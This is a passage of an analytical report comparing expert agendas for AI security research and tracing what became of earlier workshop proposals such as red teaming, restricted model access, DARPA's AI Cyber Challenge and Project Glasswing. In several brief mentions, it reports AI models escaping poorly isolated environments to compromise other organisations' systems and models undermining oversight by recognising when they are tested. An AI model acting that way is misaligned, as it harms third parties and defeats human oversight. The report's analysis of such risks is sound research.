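Even a well-tested score can be misleading near a boundary. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, by CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a flaw that scores 8.9 when "critical" starts at 9.0. If scores are accurate only to within about half a point, the flaw has roughly a 40 per cent chance of belonging in the critical group. CERT/CC prefers to avoid numbers altogether where data are scarce and people disagree about how to measure.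 That seems too strict for a list of 68 candidates that somebody has to shorten, but a difference of 0.14 points between first and second place clearly deserves no attention.

It would be more honest to report groups of near-equals than numbered places. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes the foundation's comparable method for grant proposals, which estimates each proposal's rank with a range around it. The foundation can then choose by lottery among proposals whose ranges cross the funding line. The width of the ranges was partly a political choice, made to keep the lotteries small, so grouping still involves judgement, though it makes that judgement visible.

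The tallies for the 2026 importance list support a top group of four, in no particular order: deterrence, threat-intelligence sharing, agent permissions and confidential computing. Secure code generation could come just below them, since three of the four score higher on any scale, but the missing ratings make even that boundary uncertain. A funder choosing within the top group would lose little by ignoring the scores and picking the project that suits its staff, budget and influence.

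## Do separate groups of experts choose the same priorities?

A ranking by 14 people would deserve more trust if other groups had reached the same one independently. Since the spring of 2025, several groups have published agendas that overlap with that of the AI Security Priorities project. They appear to agree that AI security needs better tests of what AI systems can do, closer monitoring of AI agents and tighter limits on what agents can access, although not every group wants all three. But the organisers asked different questions, and some people belonged to more than one group.

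### Five other agendas

The only other numerical ranking came from a survey. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Three of the eight authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers and got answers from 53, about half of them academics. Respondents picked the categories they knew, then rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

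- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Research on predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). The next highest were tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception and persuasion, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability.

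These scores come from very few people. The 53 respondents supplied 546 ratings, apparently counting importance and tractability separately, so each area got between two and three assessments on average. Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to rank, and eight of the top 15 had only three or four raters. If one of the three people who gave the top-ranked area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, it would have come third. Averages from small groups are also more likely to be extreme, which may be why four of the top five areas had so few raters, while the area with the most (16) came sixth.

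The second agenda, on the security of AI agents, came out in June 2025. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences convened its workshop with RAND and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. Nichols and colleagues thank 12 experts by name and others who preferred to stay anonymous. The agenda groups its recommendations under three aims: protecting agents from attackers, protecting the data and goals that users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm. For each security goal, it explains why obvious solutions fail, then lists actions.

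One action is to write a specification for an agent's "bill of materials", a list of its components. A company could use the list to check whether its agents contain a component found to be vulnerable. Nichols and colleagues label each action as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need, but they don't rank them. They report that participants repeatedly raised the lack of a standard testing environment, without which nobody can compare two defences side by side.

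The Singapore Consensus is the most international of the agendas. The government of Singapore first brought scientists together to write it in April 2025, and more than 100 people from 13 countries revised it at a meeting in May 2026. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the writers compiled a draft from existing reports and sent it to the steering committee and all participants. They then rewrote it over several rounds of comments, without any voting or scoring, until it covered points of broad agreement.

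The 2025 version had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 version added a fourth, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had convinced its writers that prevention was not enough. It also gave more weight to three problems: misuse, models that anyone can download and modify, and models that undermine oversight (for example, by recognising when they are being tested). A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, beginning with "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

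In April 2026, the US National Academies held a two-day public meeting in Washington at the request of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research. The programme, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists 31 speakers and moderators. Panels covered how to define AI security, threats, how to adapt older security methods, agents, and evaluation, and an audience discussion followed each one. The organisers set aside the last 50 minutes for agreeing on research priorities. In May, D'Amico announced in *Securing AI Systems* (2026) that the meeting would inform an issue paper on priorities and gaps. The programme does not rank these subjects, so readers can learn from it only which ones the organisers thought worth a session.

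Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a list of questions it would like researchers to answer, in October 2026. *Can ChatGPT solve NCSC's hard problems?*, by the GitHub user timb-machine (2026), reproduces an older entry on how to base security assessments on data instead of individual judgement. The entry breaks the question into strands, such as how to measure the difficulty of finding flaws in a program, since a program with no known flaws may be one that nobody has examined. It ends with a statement from an NCSC chief engineer, who has to decide with little data whether the agency's own defences are good enough.

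This is a very different way to set priorities. A problem gets into the book because one agency needs the answer, and an academic who solves it can be fairly sure that the agency will read the solution. But the agency's needs may not match those of a hospital or a small business.

### Eight interventions compared

The table lists the interventions that each group ranked or put among its main priorities. "Named" means the group recommends or lists the intervention without ranking it. A dash means the intervention is not among the group's main priorities, though a long report may still discuss it. The problem book has no column because it lists questions rather than interventions.

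| Intervention | AI Security Priorities | O'Brien and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | National Academies programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threat intelligence | 2nd and 7th for importance | Outside scope | Named | Named | – |
| Permissions and identity for AI agents | 3rd for importance | Near match: access control, rated important but hard | Named | Named | Named |
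| AI that writes or checks secure code | 5th for importance | Near match: secure development, rated important but hard | Named | Near match: AI tools for defenders | Near match: secure development |
| Faster patching of software flaws | – | – | – | Named | – |
| Confidential computing | 4th for importance | Rated important but hard | – | Near match: hardware for proving compliance | – |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Near match: assessment and auditing, 8th for importance | 2nd, 3rd and 5th | Named | Named | Near match: measuring AI security |
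| Monitoring of agents at work | Near match: risk management for agents, 5th for cost-effectiveness | 4th | Named | Named | – |
| Deterring state theft and sabotage | 1st for importance | Outside scope | – | Outside scope | – |

Three rows have an entry in every column: agent permissions, secure code and capability tests. However, each depends on near matches, and the long agendas match almost anything. Bengio and colleagues list about 35 priorities across seven policy areas, plus five that apply to all of them. An agenda that named half of all conceivable defences would match about half of any other list by chance. Agreement is better evidence of shared priorities when a group could list only a few items.

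Only Bengio and colleagues named faster patching. They report that new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. When flaws are found that much faster, fixing them becomes the bottleneck. The survey and the Schmidt report predate those models. The 2026 panel may have considered patching, since it could be one of the 48 candidates that the project never disclosed. The NCSC, according to Computer Weekly, similarly wants AI agents that can find and deal with vulnerabilities faster than human defenders could. This row probably has only one entry more because of new evidence than because the choice was eccentric.

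### Same label, different proposals

Incident sharing has wide support, including from people outside these groups. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) followed several incidents in which AI models got out of poorly isolated environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Its 420 signatories want an international body to record such failures.

But the groups want different kinds of information sharing. The 2026 panel gave its second-highest importance score to a scheme for the US government to pass intelligence to AI companies. Bengio and colleagues want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. The scientists who signed the letter want companies to be required to report their own containment failures, and the reports to be made public eventually.

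An AI company might welcome the first of these and lobby against the last. The disagreement is about who has to disclose what to whom, and grouping all the proposals under one heading hides it. A government that cited the table as evidence of consensus for a reporting law would run into this disagreement as soon as it published a draft.

### Shared people, reading and money

Agreement between independent groups would be good evidence even where each was small, but these groups are connected. Nichols and Nevo worked on both the Schmidt report and the 2026 agenda. They thank Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, for contributing ideas, and she is on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Yoshua Bengio, who is also on that committee, chairs the International AI Safety Report, one of the main sources for the Singapore draft. Karson Elmgren, who contributed to the 2026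 revision, is at IAPS, the think tank with three authors on the survey.

The Washington meeting looks more separate, but it has some links to other groups. Hyrum Anderson, who co-authored the 2018 Oxford report, spoke in two sessions. Kathleen Fisher, one of the opening speakers, had recently set up a research centre at RAND. Tho Nguyen, staff director of the forum that ran the meeting, also helped with a separate rapid consultation, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026).

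The groups also read each other's work. The Singapore writers drew on other recent attempts to set research priorities, so some of their agreement with earlier agendas may come from having read them. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their initial list of areas from a single review of research challenges by Anwar and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues also cite. A defence that the review overlooked could be added only if one of the roughly 15 experts the survey team consulted thought of it.

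Funding is a less obvious link between the groups. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to pay for the Oxford report, has people on the Singapore steering committee, writing team and secretariat. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded work or invited proposals in all four of the areas that O'Brien and colleagues describe in detail in their survey. Grants help create the specialists who later answer surveys about which areas deserve funding, so expert opinion can reflect a funder's earlier choices even when everyone acts in good faith.

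A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If the errors of n groups all have the same correlation r with each other, averaging the groups' judgements is only as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five groups and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5 / 3, or about 1.7 independent groups. Even a correlation of 0.2 would reduce five groups to fewer than three. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation for these agendas. Groups ought to agree when they have all seen the same attacks, but their agreement is a problem when it comes from a shared assumption that nobody has tested.

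Confidential computing is a better example of informative agreement. The survey's respondents, mostly machine learning and computer science researchers, rated it 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability. In the 2026 project, it ranked fourth for importance, but its combined figure for effort and existing work was the largest of the 20 published. Two different methods therefore led to the same conclusion, that it is valuable but hard, and enthusiasts had little reason to call it hard. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly recommend it for programmes of two to five years and more than $10 million. However, only seven people rated it in the survey, and because their answers were anonymous, some of them could also have been on the 2026 panel.

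### 52 out of 53

O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of their 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. They take this broad optimism as a "strong signal" for funders. Since almost every expert saw work that seemed both worthwhile and achievable, a lack of good projects is a weak reason for funders to stay out of the field.

The other reading is that high ratings come easily when nothing has to be given up. Nobody asked respondents which area they would cut to pay for another. They rated an average of 5.2 areas each, so a typical respondent had about five chances to approve of something. If q is the probability that a respondent gives an area at least 4 on both scales, the probability of approving at least one area out of five is

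1 − (1 − q)⁵

When q is 0.55, this comes to 98 per cent, or 52 respondents out of 53. The result is therefore about what one would expect if respondents approved of slightly more than half the areas they rated. Across all 105 areas, that would give a funder about 58 acceptable projects, costing about $580 million at $10 million each. Few funders have that much to spend, and those that do would still need to decide which projects to fund first.

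The finding does rule something out. If respondents had approved of only three areas in ten, about 44 of them would have found one they liked, not 52. So it counts against the view that most of this research is hopeless. (The model is crude, since some people rated only one or two areas and people's ratings of related areas tend to move together.)

Respondents also had reasons to give high ratings. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting first authors whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, and encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. Researchers asked whether another $10 million would bring progress in their own speciality are unlikely to say no. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate their own field would spread this bias evenly. If it did, the order of the areas would still hold, but all the ratings would be too high, and the 52 out of 53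 figure depends on how high the ratings are.

The averages distinguish between areas better than the headline figure does, because one enthusiast's rating isn't enough to give an area a high average. Only 76 areas had enough ratings to rank. O'Brien and colleagues list 15 as averaging at least 4 on both scales, but two of these average below 4 on tractability. One of the two, research on how language models reason, scores 3.50 and also appears in the survey's list of areas that are important but hard. A funder could cite the same document to justify paying for this research now or leaving it to a larger programme.

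Asking each respondent to divide a fixed sum between areas would have produced a more useful answer, but it would have been harder, since few people know enough about both chip design and the evaluation of deception to decide how to split money between them.

### Differences that are not disagreements

The largest apparent conflict is over capability tests. O'Brien and colleagues count six of their survey's top ten areas as being about evaluating dangerous capabilities, but the 2026 importance list has only one related entry in its top ten. Much of this difference comes from how the organisers divided the subject. The survey listed tests for weapons knowledge, hacking, deception and several other things as separate areas, while the 2026 organisers combined assessment and auditing into a single candidate.

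Scope explains more of the difference. Tests of biological weapons knowledge came second in the survey, but they fall outside a project limited to AI and cybersecurity. The survey's threshold for severe harm also favours catastrophes. A respondent who saw phone fraud as many small losses might have rated a defence against it unimportant, even though those losses could total more than $10 billion.

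The scoring rule also affects which priorities rank highest. The survey multiplies importance by tractability, which lowers the rank of expensive work. Access control has an importance of 4.75, as high as tests for deception, but a tractability of 2.75 keeps it out of the top 15. If the same answers were ranked by importance alone, the top ten in the survey's main tables would include access control, supply chain security and confidential computing, and would look considerably more like the 2026 importance ranking.

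A group's priorities can also depend on who convened it. The US deterrence strategy that topped the 2026 ranking appears in no other column. It would have been very odd to find it in the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include people from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Singapore Consensus highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. A plan to punish foreigners who steal American models cannot qualify, so its absence doesn't show whether the participants would have thought it wise if asked privately.

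The choice of respondents probably pushed the survey's results towards testing and measurement. Of the 43 people who described their backgrounds, 84 per cent gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise and 7 per cent gave policy or governance. Only one worked mainly for a government. People from government made up a larger share of the 2026 workshop, and several of the measures rated highest there would need government action.

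One disagreement remains, over how freely AI agents should operate in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues treat better agent security as a way to speed up adoption, with controlled environments and monitoring to limit mistakes. The open letter asks organisations to keep models with strong hacking abilities off the internet by default, at least at first. The positions are compatible for most agents, but they conflict if a company wants to sell a highly capable one this year.

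Some of the agreement also comes from scope. Technical agendas agree that the field needs more technical research partly because their organisers had ruled out other answers. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social factors, and the Singapore Consensus excludes policy research. Yet Bengio and colleagues themselves write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems*, which updates a 1996 list, concludes that human factors and misaligned incentives often cause or prolong the hardest problems in cybersecurity.

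## What became of the interventions that earlier workshops proposed?

Experts can agree on a defence that nobody ever builds. The Oxford agenda is almost nine years old, so people have had time to act on its proposals. Each proposal raises three questions: did anyone adopt it, did it help, and did the workshop cause the adoption? The first is usually easy to answer and the last is very hard. Supporters of an agenda may be tempted to point to adoption and let readers assume that the proposal helped and that the workshop was responsible.

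### Red teaming, disclosure and restricted access

Red teaming has spread furthest. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to use it extensively, and by 2026 both companies and governments were testing leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran two simulated cyberattacks with the company's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete both. The 2026 AI Security Priorities panel rated a proposal for red-teaming specifications, so the discussion had moved from whether to red-team to how to do it well.

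The benefits of red teaming are harder to show, because outsiders seldom learn whether the developer fixed a weakness that a red team found, or whether a real attacker would have found it anyway. Computer security experts were already using red teams, so the idea did not originate in Oxford.

Confidential reporting of flaws in AI systems has made less progress. The Oxford proposal was for an equivalent of the custom for ordinary software, where researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Its purpose was to get reports early enough to prevent incidents. Anthropic follows the 90-day convention for flaws that its models find in other people's software, which is useful but isn't what was proposed. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues were still recommending reporting protocols and an information-sharing organisation for problems with AI systems themselves, and their recommendations mainly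 concern incidents that have already happened.

Restricted access looks like the agenda's greatest success. In 2018, central access was an "emerging" way of selling services such as image recognition, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether it could also be used for security. They also suggested that trusted organisations might share AI-based hacking research to look for vulnerabilities, because wider distribution would be harmful. Anthropic's Project Glasswing closely resembles that suggestion. According to the launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally.

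Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, each with looser safeguards than the last. In a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt for users without special access. They blocked 46 tasks at the defensive level and none at the red-team level, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

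The blocking works, at least on this test, so the arrangement depends on who gets approved. It is unknown whether the blocking has prevented any attacks, because attackers may have other tools. The 2018 report had already raised the question of how central access could remain viable as computing power, data and expertise spread.

### Secure hardware and formal verification

Secure hardware and formal verification are still largely unrealized. The 2026 panel ranked confidential computing fourth for importance. The candidate's wording called for "secure and production-ready" ways to protect a model's weights and code, so whoever wrote it presumably thought existing products were not good enough.

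Experts have recommended formal verification for even longer. A NATO workshop in 2017, the Oxford report in 2018, a US government workshop in 2019 and the 2026 agenda all proposed it in some form, though with different ambitions. The report of the US workshop called for methods to verify the parts of an AI system, including those that perceive, learn and decide, both separately and in combination. The 2026 agenda includes a much narrower proposal, to prove a limit on how much data an agent can send out.

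Nine years of recommendations aren't evidence for or against progress on an idea. Difficult research takes time, and a panel that likes an idea in principle will keep recommending it whether or not research on it is advancing. An agenda could show whether there has been progress by reporting what has changed since the previous one, such as the size of the largest neural network that researchers can verify.

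### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Oxford agenda also asked whether AI-based defences could spread widely enough to give defenders an advantage, and which institutions could distribute them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a directly relevant competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, describes the final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis to date.

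For the final, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

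DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, which would make the success rates 77 and 61 per cent, but later corrected the total to 63.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, not per repaired vulnerability. A success could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, which implies some 2,360 successes. Dividing the whole sum by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, but that overstates what one system would cost, because seven teams searched the same code and also found real flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems.

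A planted flaw may also differ from one that a programmer leaves by accident. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had to modify their systems after the competition to find real flaws and write readable reports. They seem to have succeeded. The finalists earned $830,000 of another $1.4 million that DARPA offered for work on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

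Infrastructure operators have been slower to take up the tools. Theori, the company that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, others trusted their own staff, and others couldn't get permission. The Oxford paper had predicted that technologically conservative organisations would get new defences late. The teams' work on open-source software may still help such organisations indirectly, because their suppliers use much of that software.

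### Project Glasswing

Glasswing is a larger effort, and nobody seriously disputes that it has found many flaws. People disagree about how many have been fixed, and the dispute is hard to follow because the published figures count different things. The figures below come from Anthropic's announcements, its public ledger of open-source findings, and a critical count by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

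| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Over 10,000 | High- or critical-severity flaws found by Anthropic and about 50 partners |
| 6 October | At least 129,000 | Verified flaws of any severity found through Glasswing, April to July |
| 6 October | 5,500 | Further verified flaws from scans of open-source software |
| 2 November | 37,966 | Findings in open-source software, most of them unconfirmed |
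| 2 November | 217 | Open-source findings marked as fixed |
| 9 November | 442 | Entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic |
| 9 November | 2 | Entries among those 442 that attackers are known to have exploited |

VulnCheck is too harsh when it compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". The 37,966 appear to be candidates, which Anthropic (2026) defines in the glossary to its ledger as everything the model flagged before any checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had been able to review roughly 6,000 by October. The 217 also leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

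The trend is harder to excuse. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, and Anthropic explained that most were still within the 90-day window. That window has since passed for those flaws. Anthropic also said that volunteers already had too much to do and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. Anthropic answers that publishing details before a patch exists would help attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check much.

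Anthropic's accuracy figure also means less than it seems to. The ledger gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent, but this covers only findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and Anthropic's definition includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers decided not to fix. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Their experience may not be typical, because curl is only one project and the newer service leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

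VulnCheck also cites the two exploited flaws as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders try to find flaws first so that attackers can't use them, so the low count alone doesn't show whether the defence worked or the flaws were never much use to anyone.

Companies that repair their own code have moved faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own programs. This fits the 2018 argument about coordination and incentives, since a company can order someone to fix a flaw in its own software, while an outsider who finds one in a volunteer's project has to report it and wait.

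### Prague, Maryland and Google

In October 2017, eight months after the Oxford meeting, a NATO research group met in Prague to discuss software agents that would patrol a military network and fight intruders faster than a person could. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, organised the results around eight questions, such as what data an agent would have and how to keep it from doing damage. To prevent such damage, they suggested physically separating weapons from any system the agent controls, or running three different agents and letting the majority decide on the next action.

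They expected such agents to become common in everyday military operations, though they didn't say when. In November 2025, specialists were still discussing how to train defensive agents in simulations so that they would work on real networks. Kott and colleagues had anticipated part of this difficulty, warning that laws and institutions might keep researchers from getting data from real systems, especially military ones. The systems in DARPA's competition are related to the Prague agents, but they repair a program's source code rather than fight an intruder on a live network.

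The US government's workshop of June 2019 had a better chance of influencing research, because people who fund research were there. It was meant to help the federal government plan future work on AI and cybersecurity. Of the nearly 70 attendees listed in Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020), seven worked for DARPA, the National Science Foundation or IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Participants split into groups of six to eight, and each group brainstormed on an assigned topic and wrote a first draft of the report's section on it during the meeting.

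The report covers topics from formal verification and game theory to job training, but it sets no priorities. The writers considered a "prescriptive task list" outside their scope. A funder could find support in the report for almost any project on AI and security, so it is hard to say that a later project followed from it. The form that closed the workshop's grant lists "Nothing to Report" under technology transfer, but this means little because the grant only paid for travel and the reporting period ended three days before the full report came out.

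A third workshop, which Google held in 2023 with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin, did sort its goals by urgency. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), by Barrett and colleagues, set short-term goals, which it described as problems that researchers should start investigating immediately, and long-term goals that would need significant research. More than three years have passed since then, so the period meant for the short-term goals has surely ended.

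A goal of this kind is almost impossible to fail, because researchers meet it as soon as they start work. A more useful goal would have been for an automated system to patch half of the planted flaws in a public test by the end of 2025. DARPA's final could then have shown whether it was met, at least for the seven systems taken together. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledged that their view was biased towards the workshop's speakers and attendees, and they recommended holding several more meetings.

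### Scenarios marked by their own authors

Organisers rarely assess their own earlier work, but one group did. In 2018, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation CNA developed four scenarios for 2025. In one, companies hand over their security to "SafetyNet", an AI network that detects intrusions and patches flaws in real time. In another, quantum computing spreads to criminals despite attempts to control it. *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) assessed how well the scenarios had done.

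Merrill and Weber credited themselves with expecting sudden jumps in technology, such as generative AI, and with seeing that governments would treat chips and AI as national assets. They had underestimated how far synthetic media would undermine trust in digital identity and how quickly governments and companies would become entangled, and had failed to foresee the importance of researchers moving between companies. They also missed the growth of ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, and called this an "ironic and unacceptable miss". The scenarios had concentrated on technology, but ransomware succeeded because of a business model in which criminals rent their tools to other criminals.

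This self-review is unusually candid but still limited, because the reviewers chose what to assess and picked broad themes. They didn't judge the four scenarios individually, so readers don't learn how close the world came to SafetyNet. The predictions counted as successes are also so general that it's hard to imagine what would have counted as a failure. For example, "Technology will advance in jumps" would have been a fairly safe prediction in any recent decade.

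The reviewers also decided which mistakes to excuse. They classed attacks through suppliers, like the pandemic, as something they couldn't have foreseen. But in 2017, the year before they published the scenarios, the NotPetya malware spread around the world through an infected update to Ukrainian accounting software. An outside reviewer would probably have counted supplier attacks as a miss. It would be fairer to write the marking scheme along with the scenarios and have someone else do the marking later.

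### What the workshops missed

The Oxford and Maryland agendas largely missed the importance of general-purpose language models. None of Oxford's 18 topics mentions them, nor does any section heading in the 2019 US report. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to write and reason about code, so a company trying to build a model that programs better can end up with a powerful hacking tool. Pre-publication review of research "specifically related to digital security", an idea from Oxford, might not have covered that work.

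The Oxford list also has no topic on the people who would have to check and fix the flaws that AI found. Maintainers have received real reports faster than they can write patches, along with large numbers of worthless AI-generated ones. A 2018 agenda that included paying maintainers of important open-source software would look prescient now.

The misbehaving AI agent is a different sort of omission, because it was deliberately left out of the Oxford agenda's scope. A funder who relied on that agenda alone would still have missed it.

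### Did the workshops cause anything?

Much of what Oxford proposed was already happening in some form. The 2018 report is open about this:

| Proposal | What the report itself mentions as existing |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Routine use in computer security |
| Disclosure of AI vulnerabilities | Private reporting of flaws in ordinary software |
| Restricted access | Companies selling image recognition without sharing the technical details |
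| Shared defensive AI | Spam filters and malware detection |
| Secure hardware | Secure processors for other purposes, but none known to be specifically for AI |
| Formal verification | DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and early work on neural networks |

The three proposals that have advanced most by 2026 (red teaming, restricted access and defensive AI) were all things that some companies were already doing. These practices could have grown this much without the workshop, but the workshop may also have sped them up.

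Defensive AI shows how hard it is to trace an idea to its source. Anthropic's launch statement for Glasswing mentions DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems held before the Oxford meeting, but not the Oxford report. The 2019 workshop report lists systems that write their own patches among current techniques, four years before DARPA's second competition began. DARPA cleared the 2023 Google workshop paper for release in the year that competition began, so someone at the agency presumably read it, but DARPA may have influenced the workshop as much as the workshop influenced DARPA.

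Oxford and Glasswing have a more direct link through two of the 2018 report's authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Working on the report may have persuaded them that dangerous models should go to trusted organisations first. Or they may have already believed it, which would explain both why they joined the project and what their company did eight years later.

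Measuring a workshop's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe for the Oxford meeting. The closest substitute is the list of measures that the participants considered and rejected. Suppose that 12 of the 18 topics on an agenda are in use eight years later, but so are 11 of 18 rejected measures of the same kind. The agenda might then explain about one adoption, and even that might be chance. The best comparison would be between candidates that narrowly made the list and those that narrowly missed it, because experts thought them about equally good.

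Some documents would also be good evidence, especially a funding call that cites an agenda and asks for something that wasn't already in the funder's plans. A citation alone is weaker evidence, since officials often decide what they want and then look for a respectable report to support it. Earlier drafts of the call or a programme manager's dated notes would help. Unusual details count for more than general ideas. If a manufacturer built a chip that releases a model only after deleting the original, as discussed in Oxford, the workshop would be a plausible source. Red teaming is too general an idea to trace to a particular workshop.

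For the 2019 workshop, a researcher could compare the calls for proposals that DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation issued in the two years before June 2019 with those from the two years after, and look for topics that appear only in the later calls. Other events in the same period would make the result harder to interpret, but the work would take only weeks.

The comparison with rejected candidates is impossible for Oxford, whose organisers never published them, and for the 2026 project unless its organisers name the other 48. Organisers may worry about embarrassing people whose ideas lost, but they could use a method from Anthropic's ledger. For each flaw it can't yet describe publicly, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Workshop organisers could publish a hash of their complete ranking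 on the day the agenda comes out and release the ranking five years later, when anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed.

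## How can a ranking be checked before years have passed?

The Oxford agenda took years to produce results that people could argue about, and a funder choosing between projects now can't wait that long. Quicker checks range from an afternoon's work to a year-long trial in working organisations, and each can catch a different fault.

| Check | Rough effort | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The same experts rate the list again a few weeks later | An hour or two each | Ratings that were close to guesses |
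| A second panel rates the list without seeing the first result | Weeks | Results that depend on who was invited |
| Structured elicitation | Weeks to months | Misunderstood questions and overconfident experts |
| A quantitative risk model | Months | Hidden assumptions about how a defence reduces harm |
| Tests in a simulated network | Weeks to months | Defences that fail against a realistic attack |
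| A pilot or randomised trial | A year or more | Defences that work in tests but not in practice |

The first four checks only collect and organise opinions, so a ranking could pass all of them and still be wrong if the experts share a mistaken belief.

### A second panel

The second panel should rate the same candidates, with the same wording and scoring guide, but in a shuffled order. Somebody else should choose its members, who must not know the first result. This is hard to arrange after publication, when anyone worth inviting may have read the list, so it is easier to run both panels beforehand.

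The organisers can then compare the two orders with a rank correlation. Suppose a second panel rated the five leading candidates of the 2026 AI Security Priorities project and produced this invented order:

| Candidate | First panel | Second panel | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Threat-intelligence sharing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
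| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Secure code generation | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14. Spearman's rank correlation for n candidates is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 84 / 120 = 0.3. Identical orders score 1, exactly opposite orders score −1, and unrelated orders score about 0. A result of 0.3 is weak evidence of agreement, since about a third of random shuffles of five items do at least as well. The two panels also have to use the same scoring rule. Ranking the 2026 panel's own reconstructed votes by plain average gives a correlation of −0.3 with the published order.

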